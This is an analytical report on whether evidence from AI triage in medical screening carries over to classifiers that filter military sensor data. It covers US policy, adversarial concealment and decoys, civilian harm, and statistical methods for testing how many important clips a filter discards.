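No public evidence ties the strike to data that a classifier had filtered out. According to published accounts, the military already had information that could have prevented the strike, but people did not pass it on or act on it. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images. Software that detects changes might have drawn attention to the walls, but it would have helped only if someone had run it on that site and acted on the result. Officials had reportedly dismissed other alerts.

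### What US policy requires

The main US rules on testing and human judgement apply to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Officials must also monitor whether changes to the system or its surroundings make new tests necessary. Medical screening programmes face the same problem of drift.

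The directive excludes unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems", so a classifier that only sorts sensor data for analysts seems to fall outside it. The same classifier would be covered if it were part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The boundary is hard to draw when the classifier's output leads to a strike within minutes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system. That would require a new definition, which suggests that the present one does not clearly cover such software.

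*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS) quotes a Defense Department official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Directive 3000.09 is less strict. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional analyst's explanation that the directive doesn't require manual control. A person may assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Even the stricter standard the official described would not protect against a filter's misses, because a person who approves every strike can judge only the information that reaches them. They would not know if the filter had discarded images of a school or an enemy launcher.

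More general rules do cover classifiers. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for every AI capability to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. They set no limit on missed objects. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 adds a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, due by June 2027. By January 2028, the department must use it to assess every major system, defined as an operational system with at least 500 users a year. Maven, with more than 20,000 users, is far above that minimum, but a specialised classifier used by one small team of analysts could fall below it. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress left the performance thresholds to the department.

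Current policy also favours speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.

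The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. The testing methods may stay partly classified, since the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

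A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked who would be responsible for reducing civilian harm from such systems. Addressing these questions would extend the safeguards from weapons to the software that recommends targets. The questions still concern what the software recommends, and an analyst would also need to know how often it misses something.

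## Which conditions of the medical evidence hold for military sensor data

Few authors compare medical and military AI directly, and those who do disagree about how much carries over. French's chapter on military ethics, *War and Technology*, argues that classifiers do best on "fairly static, consistent images" such as mammograms. In war, conditions keep changing and opponents try to mislead the classifier. A paper on responsibility for civilian harm, *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), is more hopeful and suggests that militaries could apply what medicine has learned about where AI helps and where it makes outcomes worse. *From Military to Healthcare* (2023) describes the two fields' priorities for generative AI as converging, but mainly recommends that hospitals learn from military ethics guidelines.

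*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for judging particular systems rather than AI in a whole field. That makes sense for sensor data, which includes both daily satellite images of an airfield and a drone's video of a road. Nobody appears to have tested a medical routing rule on either. Whether the medical results carry over must therefore be inferred from the conditions that made them possible.

### Whether missed objects come to light

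Screening programmes learn about most missed cancers from doctors who don't rely on the classifier's score. Militaries also learn about some of the objects they miss. Firing exposes a launcher, and intercepted messages or captured documents may expose other objects. But many missed vehicles drive away undetected, so the known misses are an unrepresentative sample.

*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that operators can in principle verify a machine's identification later and retrain the model if it was wrong. This works for detections, because there is an object to check, but less well for images in which the model detected nothing, since nobody has a reason to go back to them.

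Checking only the detections can make a poor classifier look excellent. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers and the classifier flags 60 of them. Analysts confirm all 60, and other sources later reveal 5 of the 40 it missed. The agency would then calculate a sensitivity of 92% (60 of 65 known launchers), although the true figure is 60%. Google's mammography classifier also looked much better when only screen-detected cancers counted.

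Ships are a partial exception because most large ones broadcast their identity and position by radio, which gives an agency a record that doesn't depend on its images. The agency can use this record to count how often the classifier misses a ship known to have been there. But the record leaves out ships that switch off their transmitters, which are often the ones that matter most.

When misses don't come to light, a classifier may stay in use long after it has stopped working. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, estimates how long a military would need to recover after an opponent learned to fool its classifier. It would take days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to install new software and weeks to train staff. The study gives no estimate for noticing the problem, which depends on luck,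 statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks. Interval cancers reveal such a failure late, but an agency that filters sensor data may never get equivalent evidence unless it arranges its own checks.

### What analysts would see without the filter

In European breast screening, two radiologists read every exam, so a rule that removes a reader can only reduce human attention. Military analysts have never been able to look at all their data. The Washington Times (2010) quoted Lieutenant General John Koziol, who led a Pentagon surveillance task force, as saying, "We don't have the time to try to discover data anymore." According to Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012), the Air Force's intelligence chief predicted in 2010 that the service would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". More recently, Defense One quoted an NGA fact sheet on "the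 near tripling" of the data reaching the agency's analysts.

A mediocre filter can greatly improve on such a baseline. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show something important, and analysts have time to view 10,000. If they choose at random and overlook nothing, they will find about 10 of the 100. If they instead view 10,000 images flagged by a classifier with a sensitivity of 60%, they will find 60. The same classifier would be unacceptable as the only filter in breast screening, because radiologists, who now see every exam, would not be shown 40 of every 100 cancers.

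Analysts don't choose images at random, however. If their knowledge of where to look already leads them to 50 of the 100 images, the classifier, which flags 60, adds only 10 to the total. If it is equally good at all 100, it would flag 30 of the 50 images that analysts used to find and 30 of the 50 they used to miss, so analysts would gain 30 images and lose 20. The Stockholm hospital study found a similar exchange when researchers compared a classifier alone with two radiologists.

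To tell whether a classifier has increased or reduced the attention analysts give to images, an agency needs a record of which images they opened before the classifier was introduced and what they found in them. The effect may differ between watching a naval base, where analysts may already open every image, and searching a coastline, where most images would go unseen without a classifier.

Supporters expect classifiers to free time for harder work. Air University's *Artificial intelligence can free imagery analysts to focus more on the unknown* describes how Kalweit, an intelligence official, divided analysts' work into four kinds, according to whether the place and the activity are known or unknown. Analysts spent less than 10% of their time on unknown activity in unknown places, which Kalweit considers the work best suited to people. If classifiers halved the time needed for the other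 three kinds, that share could rise to about 55%. But if the amount of data also tripled, those three kinds would take more time than analysts have, even at half the time per image.

The added attention also goes mostly to familiar objects. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, unmanned systems will alert operators only to targets the systems have been trained to find. A new type of weapon would be no easier to find than before, and would be harder to find if analysts stopped browsing images on their own. The filter adds attention overall only if managers reserve some of the time saved for that browsing.

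### Opponents who hide and adapt

Unlike a tumour, an opponent may change its appearance in response to a classifier. French warns that enemies might learn to fool a new system after its first or second use, while the troops relying on it still believe it works.

Much of the research on this threat concerns patterns designed to confuse a neural network. These patterns work well in simulations, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding objects this way is harder in the field than academic papers imply, and that methods unrelated to AI are often cheaper and more effective.

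Field tests mostly support them. CSET's *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* reports that printed patterns were far harder to use successfully when viewed from above in a desert than in earlier, easier tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the approach that worked best on a computer did not work best outdoors. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from printed decals, though their test could not rule out the modest effect they had simulated.

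The threat could still grow. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.2% for camouflage against software that detects people, and *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage meant to deceive human observers as well. Neither result shows how well a military classifier would perform, but both teams made or tested their designs for use in the physical world.

Ordinary deception is already common in Ukraine. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops leave in plain view near well-hidden real ones. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports on mannequins in trenches. Some Russian vehicles carry bold stripes that may hide them from drones, but AI experts told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that no vivid pattern will work for long. Presumably, developers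 can soon train a model to recognise it.

Deception extends beyond images, and more than one side uses it. Maurin (2026) recalls in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that his first mission in a Ukrainian command post was to make a fake radio call for Russian listeners. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that the US Army is making deception a primary task for its uncrewed vehicles.

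Average sensitivity is a poor guide when an opponent takes the most care to hide its most important equipment. Suppose a test area contains 90 trucks and 10 launchers, and the classifier detects 88 of the trucks but only 2 of the launchers because their crews conceal them carefully. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, yet it misses 8 of the 10 launchers, which are what the analysts are looking for. Aggressive cancers can also be hard to see, but nobody deliberately hides the most dangerous ones.

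Decoys do a different kind of damage by using up reviewers' time. If reviewers can check 1,000 detections a day and an opponent adds 1,000 convincing dummies to the 1,000 real objects detected, half of the real ones may go unchecked. Raising the detection threshold would shorten the queue but also exclude some real objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that enough false alarms could force a military to ignore its AI. However, a dummy beside a concealed launcher brings an analyst to the right image, which helps only if the analyst keeps looking after finding the dummy.

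Zhang and colleagues draw a practical lesson from the Second World War, when each side repeatedly defeated the other's radio and radar equipment and the advantage went to whoever noticed sooner and replaced the equipment faster. A classifier doesn't have to be impossible to fool, but its users need to find out quickly when an opponent has fooled it. That is difficult if they rarely learn about the objects it missed.

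### Changing sensors, seasons and front lines

Mammograms are less consistent than French suggests, as the trouble with Philips machines in Switzerland and a software update in Scotland showed. But a hospital knows when it installs a machine or an update, and can go back to ordinary double reading while it checks the scores. A military can't control when snowfall or a front line moving into a city changes its sensor data.

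Woo and Lee note that aerial detectors are vulnerable to changes in viewpoint, scale, light and environment. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes a targeting system that was trained on data from one vantage point and performed badly on data from another.

A model may also learn from the surroundings instead of the object. *Bad, mad, and cooked* describes a Covid model trained on scans of patients who were standing or lying down. Those lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model wrongly used a patient's position to predict risk. French describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and too many of the graduate students who saw its results trusted it. Similarly, a vehicle detector could do well on desert images partly because of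 the sand, but fail in a forest.

In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for CSIS, Kuntz (2025) expects AI errors to become more frequent and more harmful when militaries move AI into war from the fields where people have used it most. Kuntz argues that the United States urgently needs military AI to deter China, but objects that the Pentagon has no general tools for predicting how accurate a classifier will be in a new setting. NGA plans to use AI in more settings, since it wants both detections from new kinds of sensors and models that the armed services can use on autonomous systems.

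Tracking the share of cases that a classifier flags is a standard way to detect drift, but it probably won't work well on sensor data. The prevalence of breast cancer hardly changes from month to month, so if the share of exams with high scores suddenly rises, something is probably wrong with the images or the classifier. In sensor data, the number of targets can change overnight. If the share of flagged images rises from 5% to 15%, the classifier may have drifted, or an opponent may be mobilising. An agency that resets its threshold to keep the workload steady could therefore filter out evidence of a real mobilisation.

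This makes separate performance figures for each condition more important than in mammography. An overall figure for "satellite images" is not enough for someone who has to search snow-covered forest. When images come from a sensor, region or season for which nobody has measured the classifier's performance, the safest option is to send them to people, as the hospitals do with exams that have no score. If there are too few people to review them, the agency should at least record that nobody has searched those images reliably.

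### Repeated images of the same place

A woman's screening exams are years apart, but a satellite may photograph the same airfield every day, so a classifier that misses an object in one image can quickly detect it in a later one. How much this helps depends on why the classifier missed the object.

Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 100 parked aircraft in a single image. If each miss is due to chance, such as a passing shadow, the probability of missing a given aircraft in all three of three separate images is only 0.1%. But suppose instead that 6 of the 100 are under covers that always hide them from the classifier, and it misses about 4 of the other 94 by chance. After three images, almost none of the other 94 will remain undetected, but all 6 covered aircraft will. The single-image miss rate is 10% in both cases, so a test that scores each image separately can't distinguish them.

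Later images also don't help if the object has gone. Missing a change at a shipyard may delay its detection by a day, but a launcher that stops for twenty minutes may never appear in another image.

Adding a different kind of sensor can help when one kind keeps failing. The RAND scenario combines ordinary images, radar images and intercepted signals, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such combinations reduce the risk from opponents who try to fool a classifier. A cover that hides a vehicle from a camera doesn't necessarily hide its radio signals. How the system combines the results matters a great deal. The figures in this table assume that each sensor's classifier detects 80% of targets, raises a false alarm on 5% of other items, and makes errors independently of the other two.

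| Rule for flagging an item | Targets flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any of three sensors | 99% | 14% |
| At least two of three sensors | 90% | 0.7% |

The "any" rule suits a search in which people check every flag, and the "two of three" rule suits a short list for busy reviewers. The gain would be smaller than in the table because real errors are never fully independent. For example, an opponent who covers a vehicle may also order radio silence.

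Overlapping images also make test results look more certain than they are. Ten thousand satellite images may show only fifty sites, whereas ten thousand mammograms come from nearly ten thousand women. If the classifier makes the same mistake in every image of a site, the test provides little more information than fifty independent cases would, and a confidence interval calculated for ten thousand would be far too narrow.

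### Signs of civilians that a threat filter discards

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram is looking only for signs of cancer, so an exam without them rarely contains anything else that matters for the decision. An analyst who helps plan a strike needs both signs that the target is military and signs that civilians are present or that the target isn't what it seems. A classifier trained on weapons and vehicles finds only the first kind. It would correctly give a low score to an image of children in a playground, because the image shows no threat, even though that image could be the most important one of the site.

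French retells the case of Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine who in 1992 received orders to destroy three tanks on the edge of a Somali town. The turrets turned towards the American troops, and Campbell's men urged him to fire. He hesitated, and children climbed out. Enemy fighters had abandoned the tanks during the night. A tank detector would have correctly identified the tanks, so no measure of its accuracy could have revealed the danger to the children. French argues more generally that the kinds of errors matter as well as their number.

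Evidence of civilians can also appear only briefly. In a drone crew's transcript published in CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, the crew had a report of "21 males, no females" in a group of vehicles. They later saw what looked like three women and two children who might be trying to surrender. One of the crew suggested that the women and children had never got out at the earlier stops. The transcript is about people watching video rather than a classifier, and it shows that human attention is an imperfect safeguard. But if software had kept only the frames showing weapons or military vehicles, it might have discarded the few that showed the women and children.

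Identifying a site sometimes requires several images. One image of a crowd at a gate reveals little, but images of a crowd at the same gate at eight o'clock every weekday suggest a school. A filter that judges each image separately could discard all of them and so remove the pattern. A detector designed to flag vehicles and weapons would probably also have missed the new walls at Minab.

Filtering military sensor data is a legal matter as well as a question of efficiency. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that attackers who use AI must still distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* emphasises that the duties of constant care and precaution apply before that weighing as well as during it. Commanders therefore need information about civilians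 early, when a filter may already be limiting what analysts see. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) adds that urban infrastructure is deeply interconnected. By inference, a classifier that correctly finds a military radar may have no label for the power line that the radar shares with a hospital.

Developers could also train classifiers to look for civilians. French would welcome a system that nudged troops towards assuming that someone is a noncombatant. Such a system would need a much lower threshold than a threat detector, because missing civilians may get them killed, which is far worse than having to look again after a false alarm.

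A simpler safeguard would be to use the filter only to find possible targets, and to ignore its scores when checking those targets. Before a strike, analysts would retrieve all recent images of the place, including those that scored low. Reviewing 30 daily images at one minute each would take half an hour per target. Checking 1,000 targets a day would take 500 hours, or about 60 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The agency would also have to keep the low-scored images.

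### What follows a detection

When an AI score suggests breast cancer, doctors do further tests, usually including a biopsy, before they treat the woman. The biopsy is especially valuable because it provides a different kind of evidence from the image. A second analyst who looks at the same satellite image is more like a second radiologist than a biopsy. A different sensor, or a person on the ground, is closer to a biopsy.

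These later tests matter because most detections of a rare target are wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers, and a classifier detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of the other vehicles. It would flag 90 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so about one flag in 12 would be right. That is somewhat worse than the German recalls, where one in seven found cancer. That rate is acceptable in screening because a false alarm usually leads only to an anxious wait and an ultrasound.

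wildetruth, in *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, a commentator's newsletter, uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that mass screening for rare targets is doomed when the follow-up itself causes harm. The newsletter puts mammography in the same class as Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings to attack. The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison hides a large difference in what happens next. A military flag that only sends another drone to look is closer to mammography than one that leads directly to a strike.

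Militaries have checks between a detection and an attack, but commanders can shorten them. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war were ten times as many as was possible before Maven. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that such speed can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and that a military can't use a time limit it chose itself to excuse a missing precaution.

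The opponent sometimes determines how much time people have to review sensor detections. Kuntz describes a network of sensors and weapons that could stop an invasion by finding hundreds or thousands of targets and allocating weapons to them, possibly without a human decision for each shot. If heavy forces can cross a border before people could review the detections, careful review may mean losing. Kuntz's condition for such a network is being able to predict its errors, which the Pentagon currently can't do.

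Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* extends the supporters' case by arguing that people exercise control mainly when they design a system, because a good design balances the risks consistently and last-minute supervision can't reliably rescue a bad one. The experiments on radiologists support the point about supervision, since even very experienced readers often followed wrong advice. But a consistent balance is only an advantage if somebody can check that it is the right one, as the Swedish researchers could with interval cancers.

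There is little direct evidence on how soldiers use such advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is limited, and describes an experiment that compares future officers at the US Military Academy with members of the public on a target identification task. Until there is more military evidence, the radiology experiments are a reasonable warning, though radiologists have more time and face less danger.

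### The strongest and weakest cases for transfer

The seven conditions tend to hold or fail together. This table applies them to two tasks at opposite ends of the range, and its entries are inferences from how each task works.

| Condition | Repeated satellite images of a fixed site | Fast search for a mobile, concealed target |
|---|---|---|
| Misses come to light | Often, in later images | Only if the target acts or another source reveals it |
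| Known human baseline | Yes, if analysts already open every image | No, and often nobody would have looked |
| Target doesn't adapt | Partly, since the owner can use covers and decoys | No |
| Slow change | Mostly, apart from seasons and new sensors | No |
| Later images correct errors | Yes, for visible objects that stay | Seldom |
| Evidence about civilians | Available, if the agency keeps its archive | Little time to gather any |
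| Further checks before force | Usually possible | Perhaps only minutes |

The medical evidence offers guidance for fixed sites, especially for rules that reduce human viewing without ending it. Suppose an agency gets daily images of 50 airfields, or 350 a week, and the classifier flags a change in 70 of them. Analysts could open those 70 and at least one image of every site each week. They would view at most 120 images, about a third of the total. If the classifier missed a lasting change, an analyst would view an image of it within a week. This limit resembles the maximum waiting time in the simulated X-ray queue. Whether a week is acceptable depends on the site, and covers or decoys could still fool the analyst.

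The medical results offer little support for using a classifier in the fast search, yet it may add the most there. If nobody would otherwise search the area, finding one launcher in three is a clear gain. The danger is that commanders may read too much into an empty result. If they think there is a 50% chance that a launcher is in the area, and the classifier has a one-in-three chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 40%. The empty search would therefore be very weak evidence that a road is safe. In the Norwegian archive, a low score was good evidence of a healthy breast, because the chance of cancer fell from about 8 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000 when the score was below the 70% threshold.

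## Testing a sensor-data classifier before analysts depend on it

Medical researchers tested triage first on archived exams, then on live exams that people still read, and only later used a classifier in place of a reader. An agency with sensor data can follow the same order. Its main difficulty is that no patient returns with symptoms to reveal a miss, so the agency has to look for misses itself. In the procedure below, analysts keep seeing everything they normally would until the agency starts switching the filter on and off. Before then, the agency also needs to set a maximum waiting time and write rules for stopping.

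### The rule, the miss and the margin

A written routing rule specifies the sensor, the classifier version, the threshold, and what happens to clips above it, below it, or without a score. The main choice is whether low-scored clips are reviewed by one analyst instead of two, reviewed later, or stored without review. Storing them without review saves the most time, while reviewing them later leaves a chance to correct mistakes. The agency can test the wording by giving two offices the rule and the same 100 scored clips. If the offices route the clips differently, the rule is too vague to test.

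Misses can be counted by clip or by event. If a launcher appears in six clips and the filter keeps one, it has missed five clips but no events. Counting events is closer to what a commander needs to know, but it takes more work because somebody must first establish which clips show the same launcher. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate with its performance in operations, which is a reason to count events. The definition of a miss should also specify whether losing a clip of civilians near a possible target counts. If experienced analysts apply the definition to the same clips and often disagree, later test results will mean little.

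The agency should then set the margin before anyone sees results. A relative margin like MASAI's 20% suits a site where analysts already open every image, because the filter can be compared with their miss rate. Where most data go unseen, an absolute limit is easier to apply, such as 5 discarded important clips per 100,000. But an absolute limit can be much looser than it looks. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), a mathematical study of filters that decide what people review, gives the example of a set in which 1% of items matter. A guarantee that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the whole set would still allow the filter to miss half of what matters. Each important type of target also needs its own margin, since a filter with a low average miss rate could still discard nearly every launcher.

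An agency may test several thresholds at once if it lists them in advance and holds each to a stricter standard. With four thresholds, each needs about 46% more clean checks than a single threshold would. If the filter fails and its developers adjust it in response to the misses, the agency needs a fresh sample to test the new version, because the old sample would only show that the developers had fixed the errors they knew about.

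### Shadow running on archived and live data

During the shadow run, analysts should work as usual without seeing the classifier's scores. Testing can start soonest with archived clips, since a year of them covers every season and some have known outcomes. Live clips reveal problems that don't show up in an archive, such as damaged files, late scores or a threshold that no longer fits. The live run should include every sensor and region where the filter will be used. If the live run ends before winter, analysts should keep reviewing snow-covered scenes as usual.

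The signs of failure would be many clips without a score, a share of low-scored clips very different from that in the archive, or low scores on clips that analysts reported as important. Looking up the scores of reported clips takes almost no work, but it can only find misses among the clips that analysts chose to open.

The developers should not supply all the test data. A US Department of Defense testing manual (DoD, 2024) requires testers to hold back an independent test set that the developers never see. This set must be realistic and include examples unlike the training data.

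Testing on archived clips and in shadow runs mostly measures average performance. DoD's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) recommends measuring the worst case separately, because very small changes in the input can sharply change a model's output. Standard test plans try a few conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, but a detector that works at noon and at dusk could still fail at some sun angle in between. The guidebook therefore suggests sequential searches for failures, in which each result determines the next test. A tester might vary the shadow, viewing angle and camouflage until the detector misses a vehicle. Such a search can find a failure but doesn't measure how often it will occur, and the automated tools for running it need an accredited simulator.

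### How many discarded clips to check

The agency also needs people to read clips that the filter would have discarded. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that checking the kept items, however many, cannot establish an upper limit on how many relevant items the filter missed. The kept items would look exactly the same even if every discarded item were relevant.

The readers shouldn't know the classifier's scores. Lawyers face this problem when they use software to decide which of millions of documents to review before handing the relevant ones to the other side. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association for electronic evidence specialists, warns of bias when reviewers know that all their documents were previously judged irrelevant. Mixing discarded clips with kept ones, some of which show targets, gives readers a reason to keep searching. The unit's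 own analysts know the area best, but outside analysts have less stake in the result. Either group will miss some targets, and if they miss a third, the agency needs 50% more checks to reach the same conclusion.

In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 clips matter, and the filter discards 70,000 clips, including 5 that matter. A random check of 1,000 discarded clips would miss all 5 of them 93% of the time.

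If a share p of the discarded clips are important, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if n checks find no important clips, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. The last column of this table assumes that analysts find all 95 important clips among the 30,000 that the filter keeps.

| Clean checks | Misses that many checks would find on average | Upper bound on important clips discarded | Sensitivity at that bound |
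|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 210 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 21 | 82% |
| 42,000 | 3 | 5 | 95% |

A filter could therefore pass a check of 1,000 clips with no errors found and still discard more than two thirds of everything important. Showing that the error rate is below 5 in 70,000 takes about 42,000 checks with no errors found, or 700 hours at one minute each. If the agency wants to know only about these 70,000 clips and not future ones, about 31,500 checks are enough, because each check leaves fewer clips in doubt.

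The filter in the example would probably fail either test, since it discards 5 important clips and 42,000 checks would find about 3 of them. Even a filter that discarded only one important clip would fail the smaller test 45% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that, however cleverly testers choose which clips to check, the number of checks needed to rule out a given number of misses grows roughly in proportion to the size of the discarded pile divided by that number of misses.

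Finding a few misses in a sample also leaves the classifier's sensitivity uncertain. In an example from ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discarded ones. The whole discarded pile could contain from 60 to 810 relevant documents, which puts the review's sensitivity between 83% and 99%. That range may be good enough for a lawsuit, but relevant documents are about 40 times as common in that sample as important clips are in the discarded pile here.

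In MASAI, almost 106,000 women took part and 175 had interval cancers, about one per 600. Even with that many women, the confidence interval that Gommers and colleagues report included an increase of up to 18% in interval cancers with the classifier. The hypothetical filter discards one important clip per 20,000. To find 175 such misses, people would have to run 3.5 million clips through the filter and view the roughly 2.5 million it discarded. The Swedish researchers needed no such review because they learned of the interval cancers from diagnoses that doctors made anyway.

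### Finding misses with fewer checks

An agency can first search the discarded clips that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. In the Norwegian archive, cancers were far more common there than among the lowest scores. Suppose that 4 of the 5 missed clips are among the 7,000 highest-scored clips in the discarded pile. Careful readers would find all 4 by viewing those 7,000, whereas 7,000 random checks would find 0.5 on average. However, this search can miss a well-covered vehicle, which may score near zero because the classifier detects nothing of it. Checking another 3,000 of the remaining 63,000 clips and finding no misses would still not rule out 63 misses among them.

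Testing with planted items takes far fewer checks because the number needed doesn't depend on how rare real targets are. If the agency inserts 60 clips with known targets and the filter keeps them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. This result applies only to targets like those in the planted clips. The clips must come from staged scenes or show targets somebody has already found, so the best-hidden enemy equipment will be missing. The agency also has to remove every planted clip before anyone acts on it.

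A second sensor can reveal targets without using the filter's images. If radar locates 40 vehicles and the filter discarded the matching clips of 2, its miss rate for those vehicles is 5%. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a medical precedent. Researchers invited women whose mammograms were negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% to join a trial that randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. An agency could send a second sensor to places whose clips scored just below the threshold. However, the count will omit vehicles hidden from both sensors, and the second sensor may be needed elsewhere.

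Later ground reports are the closest equivalent to interval cancers. When troops find a launcher, the agency can check how the filter scored the stored clips of that place. Such reports can reveal kinds of target that nobody thought to plant. But they arrive late and mostly concern equipment that fired or that troops happened to reach. The agency also can't make this check if it has deleted the clips.

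Planted clips can reveal a sudden failure within days, and reviewing clips that score near the threshold helps determine where to set it. Random checks are slow, but unlike the other methods they give every discarded clip a chance of being checked, so they should continue for as long as the filter runs.

### Comparing the work with and without the filter

Even when a filter discards almost nothing important, the overall procedure can perform poorly if analysts overlook targets in the clips it keeps. ACEDS describes a 2026 comparison by the law firm Redgrave in which a document review reported 100% sensitivity because a sample of the discarded documents contained nothing relevant. A blinded expert then read a random sample of all the documents and put the figure at 64%. Human reviewers had opened many of the missed documents and wrongly marked them as irrelevant.

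An agency should sample the clips analysts viewed and dismissed as well as those they never saw. It can then compare two complete procedures on the same data, as the Córdoba trial did. One team chooses clips in the usual way, and another views those the filter keeps. Neither team sees the other's findings, but the commander gets both and so loses nothing that ordinary work would have found.

Suppose each team in the invented example views 30,000 clips. The usual team finds 60 of the 100 important ones and the filter team finds 85. Both teams find 52 of the same clips, so the filter team finds 33 that the usual team misses, and misses 8 that the usual team finds. The agency should examine those 8. If the filter discarded 3 and analysts overlooked the other 5, a lower threshold could recover only the 3. If most of the 8 show the same kind of launcher, the agency should not use the filter to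 search for that launcher, despite the filter team's higher total.

The paired comparison takes twice the staff, and it can't count the 7 important clips that neither team found. It also doesn't show how people work once they know that nobody else will look. To learn that, the agency has to switch the filter on in randomly chosen periods and off in the rest. If commanders choose the periods, they will probably switch it on when the workload is heaviest, and busy shifts differ from quiet ones in other ways too.

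Switching by shift gives many comparisons in a short time, but one shift's backlog can affect the next, as probably happened with X-rays in the LungIMPACT trial. Switching by day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A third design, the stepped-wedge trial, starts the filter at one site after another in random order. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions a stroke trial of this type. The design suits an agency that plans to introduce the filter everywhere, since no site has to switch back. But if the war changes during the rollout, the agency may mistake that change for an effect of the filter.

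If analysts find four important clips per shift, the agency needs about 90 shifts with the filter and 90 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% drop in that number. It would need more in practice, because important clips come in clusters when a convoy passes. A burst of late discoveries just after each switch back to ordinary work would suggest that targets had gone unnoticed while the filter was on.

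### How long a clip may wait and what stops the filter

Once the filter is live, low-scored clips need a maximum waiting time, after which an analyst views them. The limit can apply to each clip or to each site. A limit per clip gives the most protection but may be impossible to meet. If 70,000 low-scored clips arrive each week and analysts have time for 7,000, nine in ten will go unviewed however long the limit is. A limit per site, such as one clip of every site each day, needs far fewer viewings but will mostly catch lasting changes.

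The agency should also count the clips that exceed the limit. If that number grows every week, the filter is doing more than delaying clips, and the agency should hold it to the stricter standard for a filter that rules out clips without human review.

MASAI's researchers decided in advance what drop in detection would stop the trial. An agency could also set its stopping triggers in advance, using signals that arrive sooner. The triggers in this table are invented for the example above.

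| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planted clips | The filter discards 7 or more of 60 in a week | Return to ordinary review for that sensor |
| Ground report or second sensor | One discarded clip shows a launcher | Stop filtering in launcher searches and search the stored clips |
| Share of low-scored clips | It moves more than 5 points from 70% | Read a sample the same day to tell drift from a real change in activity |
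| Clips past the waiting limit | The number grows for two weeks | Add analysts or treat the rule as one with no reader |
| New software or sensor | Any change | Return to shadow running |

With a true miss rate of 5%, the trigger for planted clips would stop the filter by mistake in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the miss rate rose to 20%, the trigger would stop the filter in about 97% of weeks. A trigger of 5 would react to smaller changes but cause more false alarms.

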